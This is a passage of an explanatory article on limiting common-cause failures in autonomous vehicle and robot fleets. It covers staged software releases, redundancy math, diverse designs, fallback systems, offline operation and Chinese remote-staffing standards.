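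A test of a repair needs at least three sets of recordings: situations where the old software moved the car when it should have stayed still, situations where it was right to move, and a large sample of ordinary driving, where the repair should change nothing. Engineers can run all the recordings through both versions of the software and look only at the situations where the decisions differ. Suppose the decisions differ in 120 of 50,000 situations, and 100 of those are cars now waiting for a school bus. People can examine the remaining 20 individually in an afternoon.

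Testing each change separately would not have caught the original fault, which required both a new prediction method and an old rule. A release with 40 changes, in software with 500 older rules, has 40 × 500 = 20,000 pairs of one new part and one old rule, not counting combinations of new parts. That is too many to test carefully, but engineers can narrow the list by checking which older rules use the output of the part that changed. For the August release, the list would have been every rule that relies on predictions of what other road users intend, including the rule about blocking priority vehicles.

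A small repair is easier to check than a large one. Waymo's hotfix also included other improvements to the cars' behavior around school buses. These may have prevented some passings that the main correction would have missed, but they also make the results harder to interpret. Even if the passings had stopped at once, nobody outside Waymo could have told which change stopped them. It will also be harder to identify any addition that caused some of the later incidents.

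Some repairs reduce one kind of failure but increase another, and the repair for the flooding fault is likely to be one of them. Suppose that on a rainy day a fleet meets 10,000 patches of standing water on fast roads, five of them too deep to cross. The old software stops for three of the five and for ten harmless puddles. Engineers make it more cautious, and it now stops for all five and for 200 harmless puddles. The repair has prevented two cars from driving into deep water and caused 190 extra stops in fast traffic and poor visibility. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often such a stop leads to a rear-end collision, which a test that counted only flooded cars would not measure.

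To catch faults that testing missed, the operator should compare the rates of all kinds of incident on the road before and after an update, including kinds that seem unrelated to the repair. Sending the update to a few machines first limits the damage if something is wrong. The 3 ÷ n rule gives an idea of how long to watch. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in the fall of 2025. At that pace, about ten days without a given kind of failure would bring the upper limit on its rate below one in a million miles, and 15 weeks would bring it below one in ten million.

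By then the cars would probably be running a different release, and miles driven with one release are weak evidence about the next. Koopman makes the same point about the school buses. An operator can reuse evidence from an earlier release only for the parts that a change could not have affected. In August 2025, the rule about blocking buses seemed to be one of those parts.

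## Designing a fleet so that one fault reaches fewer machines

Some faults will get past every test, so operators also design fleets to limit the damage. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, plans for groups of computing satellites that robots would maintain, but one of the paper's formulas suits any fleet. The share of a year's capacity lost to temporary common failures is roughly

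(events per year × share of the fleet affected × hours until recovery) ÷ 8,760,

added up over all the causes. A server failure that stops 1,000 robots for six hours once a year costs 6,000 robot-hours, or about 0.07 percent of the total. A bad release that stops 200 of them for 30 hours costs the same.

An operator can reduce each of the three factors. Staged releases and mixed designs lower the share of the fleet affected, fallback systems and offline operation prevent some stops, and spare staff shorten the rest.

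### Releasing software in stages

In a staged release, the operator installs new software on a small trial group, watches it for a set time and then adds more machines in steps. In Turyshev's plan for satellites, the trial uses non-critical equipment. The software then goes to one separately protected part of the system at a time, and the old version returns automatically if power, temperature, errors or performance go out of range.

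If p is the chance that a release has a hidden defect, and f is the share of capacity running it before anyone notices, the expected exposure is p × f. A trial limits f if the defect shows up during the trial, but it doesn't necessarily reduce p.

Suppose a company has 3,800 robotaxis, and each meets a certain situation twice a day. A new release has a fault that shows once in 5,000 such encounters. The company tries the release on 38 cars for a week, which gives 38 × 2 × 7 = 532 encounters. The chance of at least one failure is

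1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^532 ≈ 0.10.

Nine times out of ten, the trial doesn't reveal the fault, so every car gets it. The full fleet has 7,600 encounters a day, so it then has about three failures every two days.

| Cars with the new release | Time | Encounters | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 week | 532 | 10% |
| 38 | 4 weeks | 2,128 | 35% |
| 380 | 1 week | 5,320 | 65% |
| 380 | 20 days | 15,200 | 95% |
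| 3,800 | 1 week | 53,200 | Nearly 100% |

Small trials are much better at catching frequent faults than rare ones. If the fault appeared once in 50 encounters, the 38 cars would fail about 11 times in their week-long trial, while the full fleet would fail about 152 times a day.

The table is also based on the assumption that somebody notices and understands the first failure. Waymo rolled out its school-bus release gradually, but this did not stop the fault, and the first known failure came only after most of the fleet had the new software.

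A trial group also has to encounter the trigger. If all 38 cars are in Phoenix, the operator learns little about how the release handles snow. Expanding one city at a time keeps a bad release out of the other cities, but a trigger present only in the last city stays hidden until the end. An operator can get some of both benefits by starting with a few cars in every city and then expanding city by city.

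Maps, settings and data files need to be released in stages, just as programs do. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but these data files went to everybody at once. CrowdStrike later promised to release them in stages too.

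Commands can reach a whole fleet even faster than files. Turyshev proposes requiring two people or two separate authorities to approve any cluster-wide software change or broad power shutdown. One of the two published explanations for the Wuhan stoppage is that engineers caused it. If so, a similar rule for stop commands would help.

Staging delays a release and requires the operator to support two releases at once. The delay matters most when the new release is a repair. If the old fault causes 1.5 failures a day across the fleet, trying the repair on a tenth of the cars for 20 days allows about 27 more failures in the cars still waiting. An urgent repair therefore justifies a shorter trial than a new feature, even though a hurried repair is more likely to contain a fault of its own.

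### Why spare machines help so little

How much spare machines can help depends on the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose a warehouse owns 12 robots and needs 10 of them. Each robot is out of service 2.5 percent of the time, and the beta factor is 20 percent. If common and independent failures last equally long, common failures stop all the robots 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 percent of the time. Each robot's own breakdowns account for the other 2 percent.

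The warehouse has enough robots when there is no common failure and at least ten robots are free of their own breakdowns. So

availability ≈ (1 − q) × availability with independent failures alone.

With independent failures alone, at least ten of the 12 robots work 99.85 percent of the time. Multiplying by 0.995 gives 99.35 percent.

| Arrangement | Hours a year short of robots, independent failures alone | Hours a year short of robots, all failures |
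|---|---|---|
| 12 robots, q = 0.5% | 13 | 57 |
| 13 robots, q = 0.5% | 1 | 45 |
| 12 robots, q = 0.25% | 13 | 35 |

Adding a thirteenth robot almost eliminates the shortages caused by independent breakdowns, but common failures would still leave the warehouse short of robots for about 44 hours a year, even with a fleet of 100. Halving q would reduce shortages more than adding any number of spares.

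The formula assumes that a common failure stops every machine. Deleuze, Brinzei and Villaume (2014) consider this assumption suitable for a few components but very pessimistic for several dozen. Their study of control systems in nuclear plants, *REPRESENTATION DES DEFAILLANCES DE CAUSE COMMUNE D'UN SYSTEME PROGRAMME DE GRANDE TAILLE*, uses a model that adds weaker shocks, in which each component fails with some probability. By default, the model sets weaker shocks to be 81 times as frequent as shocks that disable everything, and gives each component a 20 or 33 percent chance of failing in a weaker shock.

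If every common cause stopped the whole fleet, the fleet of 1,000 robots with a beta factor of 1 percent would stop completely about once in 274 years. If each common cause instead stopped a fifth of the robots on average, the same beta factor would mean that about 200 robots stopped together about once in 55 years. An operator would then need fewer recovery staff, but would need them about five times as often.

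### What a second design adds

An operator can split a fleet between two models or two complete designs. Suppose each design has a fault that stops all its machines once every ten years. A fleet of 1,000 identical robots stops completely once every ten years. If the fleet is split evenly between two designs, 500 robots stop every five years on average. The average loss is the same, but the largest stoppage is half the size, provided the two designs do not fail at the same time.

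John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

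Each version was good on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input roughly 130 times. That happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

Using different versions still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have been wrong about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 times for an average single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong about once in a million.

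Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why programmers who work separately make mistakes on the same inputs. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. The chance that one version fails is the average of θ over all inputs, and the chance that two versions both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

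Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, that is, if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. One version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A laser sensor works in the dark, for example, so a robot that relies on lasers may succeed where one that relies on cameras fails. Two teams that train camera models on similar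 recordings have less reason to expect this benefit.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Measurements of language models suggest that changing the supplier only partly reduces shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become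 more capable.

Agreement on the same wrong answer matters most when models vote. In a mixed fleet, each robot usually follows its own model, so two robots that block a road for different reasons still both block it. The robot-arm tests in *VLA-REPLICA* are closer to a mixed fleet than to a vote. Their results suggest that if one robot failed a scene and 100 others then faced it, about 76 would fail if they all ran the first robot's model, and about 67 if half ran a different one. The models in those tests failed about half of their scenes, so the figures may not apply to rare failures in a good commercial fleet.

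Using different models also can't help much if they all rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated three reviewers who vote on changes to computer systems, such as deleting a copy of a database. In the faulty runs, one source of evidence was wrong. For example, it might show that nobody was using the database when people were. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs in which the reviewers approved an unsafe change.

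| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3 | 74.4 |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8 | 72.7 |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.72 | 0.11 |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7 | 0.06 |

Separate evidence also made the reviewers disagree in 91 percent of cases instead of 26 percent, which would warn an operator that something was wrong. When all the reviewers shared the false evidence, every unsafe change passed, even with seven reviewers and a majority rule.

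Each reviewer in the simulation was a programmed set of probabilities, not a real language model, so changing the model label could hardly change the result. He and Yu also left faults in a shared model out of this comparison. The 97.3 and 96.8 percent figures therefore can't show how much a different model would help against a fault in the model itself, though they do show that several approvals add little evidence when one false source reaches all the reviewers. Likewise, ten delivery robots that avoid a hole wrongly marked on their shared map provide only one report of a hole.

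### The case for a single design

A second design also needs its own testing. If a company drives ten million test miles without a certain failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on that failure's rate is about 0.3 per million miles. If the company splits those miles equally between two designs, the limit for each is about 0.6. Each half of the fleet also takes twice as long to encounter a rare trigger, and engineers have fewer similar failures from which to find a pattern. When they find a fault in one design, they have to check whether the other has it too.

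The computer scientist Lui Sha argued in 2001 that several versions of a program can be less reliable than one if they share one budget, because each gets less attention. AI may weaken that argument by making new versions cheaper to write. *Galápagos* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to write variants of a program and then checks that they behave identically. This can protect against errors made when a computer translates the program into machine instructions. But a variant proved equivalent to the original keeps any wrong rule in it, such as a rule to keep driving when blocking a bus.

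Some differences between machines do little to limit how far a fault reaches. Waymo's cars have two generations of hardware, but its flooding recall covered both. Airbus built much more diversity into the A320 airliner, which has two kinds of flight control computer with different processors and software. The expense is easier to justify in an airliner, which can't pull over and where a common failure could kill everybody on board.

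For most robot fleets, such as those that deliver parcels, one well-tested design with staged releases is probably the better use of money. A hospital that depends on its robots for urgent medicines has more reason to mix designs, since half the robots may be enough to keep the wards supplied if one design fails. It should choose designs with different sensors and training data, and check against recorded failures that the two fail in different situations.

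### Fallback systems that fail for different reasons

A fallback system takes over when the main one fails. It can be much simpler because it has to do only one thing, such as braking before an obstacle. Sha proposed having a complicated controller do the normal work and a simple, thoroughly checked one take over if the first endangers the system.

A backup that copies the main system gives no protection against a design fault. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two identical navigation units, one of them a backup. During the flight, a number grew too large for the space the software had reserved for it. This shut down the backup and, a fraction of a second later, the active unit. The rocket veered off course and broke apart less than a minute after launch.

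Shared sensors can undo most of the benefit even if the software differs. Suppose a robot's main system misses one obstacle in 10,000, and a separate braking system misses one in 100. If they fail independently, both miss one obstacle in a million. But if half of the main system's misses happen because mud covers a camera that both systems use, the fallback misses all of those too. The share of the main system's misses that get past the fallback is

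0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505,

so the robot hits about one obstacle in 20,000. The fallback that should have made it 100 times safer has made it about twice as safe.

A fallback can also cause failures. If it brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week makes 200 unnecessary hard stops a week. Uber delayed braking in its test cars because of false alarms like these. Every machine usually has the same fallback, so a fault in it is as widely shared as a fault in the main software. Operators therefore need to test the fallback and release changes to it in stages too.

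### Working without a connection

If every machine stops when it loses its connection, a network failure can stop the whole fleet. To avoid this, the operator can store maps and rules on each machine and let it continue for a limited time. Suppose a city's mobile network fails 20 times a year: 15 times for less than a minute, four times for up to ten minutes and once for an hour. Letting cars drive on for ten minutes after they lose contact, instead of stopping immediately, would reduce the number of mass stops from 20 to at most one. Ten minutes into the hour-long failure, many of the cars would already have finished their rides or found a place to park.

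During those ten minutes, staff can't tell a car about a new road closure, respond to its requests for help or stop it if it drives badly. An operator may therefore let the car finish a ride on familiar streets but not start another. Being able to finish a ride without staff help is also useful when the connection works but the staff are overloaded, as in the San Francisco blackout.

When the network returns, hundreds of cars signing in at once can overload the server and cause another failure. If 800 cars each wait a random time up to two minutes before signing in, the server receives about seven requests a second.

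After the Wuhan stoppage, China's industry ministry completed a draft standard for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, the draft required a car with an unstable connection or no working remote assistance to handle the situation with its own systems rather than leave it to remote staff. Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reports that the public could comment from June 17 to 24.

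*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that the authorities issued the final standard on July 30 as GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory standard specifically for level 3 and level 4 systems. It takes effect on July 1, 2027. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) lists remote assistance among the standard's subjects, but published summaries do not repeat the draft's wording on lost connections.

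The final standard also covers where a car should stop. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, explains in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that a level 4 car making a fallback stop should do so in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. The cars that stopped on Wuhan's elevated roads did not meet that aim, whatever the cause. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* names a Baidu company among the drafters, along with car makers and other suppliers. These companies know the technology well, but they also have an interest in rules that their own cars can meet. The standard is not yet in force, so there is no evidence of how cars approved under it will behave in a real outage.

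### Paying for staff who are usually idle

Chinese cities also set minimum staffing levels. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes Shanghai's rules, though its author used language models to compile it and warns that it is not authoritative. The rules, introduced in October 2026 for cars in tests and demonstrations, normally require one remote safety officer per car, but the authorities can allow one for every three. Jiangmen, in southern China, requires at least one for every three. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people for the 3,000 cars it had in March 2026, when it had 70 remote operators. The jobs may differ, since Waymo's staff only advise the cars.

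In the earlier example of 800 cars, the blackout caused six requests per car per hour, and 40 helpers, or one for every 20 cars, could keep up. One helper for every three cars would mean about 267 people, enough to handle 40 requests per car per hour. Most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

Sharing staff between cities is cheaper than giving each city its own emergency team. Suppose ten such cities each need 12 helpers on an ordinary day and 40 in an emergency. Separate teams large enough for an emergency would need 400 people. A shared team that can handle one emergency at a time needs 9 × 12 + 40 = 148. This works well for local blackouts, which rarely strike two cities at once. But a faulty release could cause emergencies in all ten cities on the same day, leaving the shared team 252 people short. Operators that share staff therefore have another reason to avoid updating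 all their cities together.

Some stopped cars need staff on site. Shanghai's rules require operators to dispatch staff within 15 minutes to a driverless car that can't move. This is manageable for one car, but if 100 cars stop at once and ten crews each need 25 minutes per car, including the drive, the last car waits more than four hours. If cars can pull over by themselves, the operator needs fewer crews, and those crews meet less traffic on the way.
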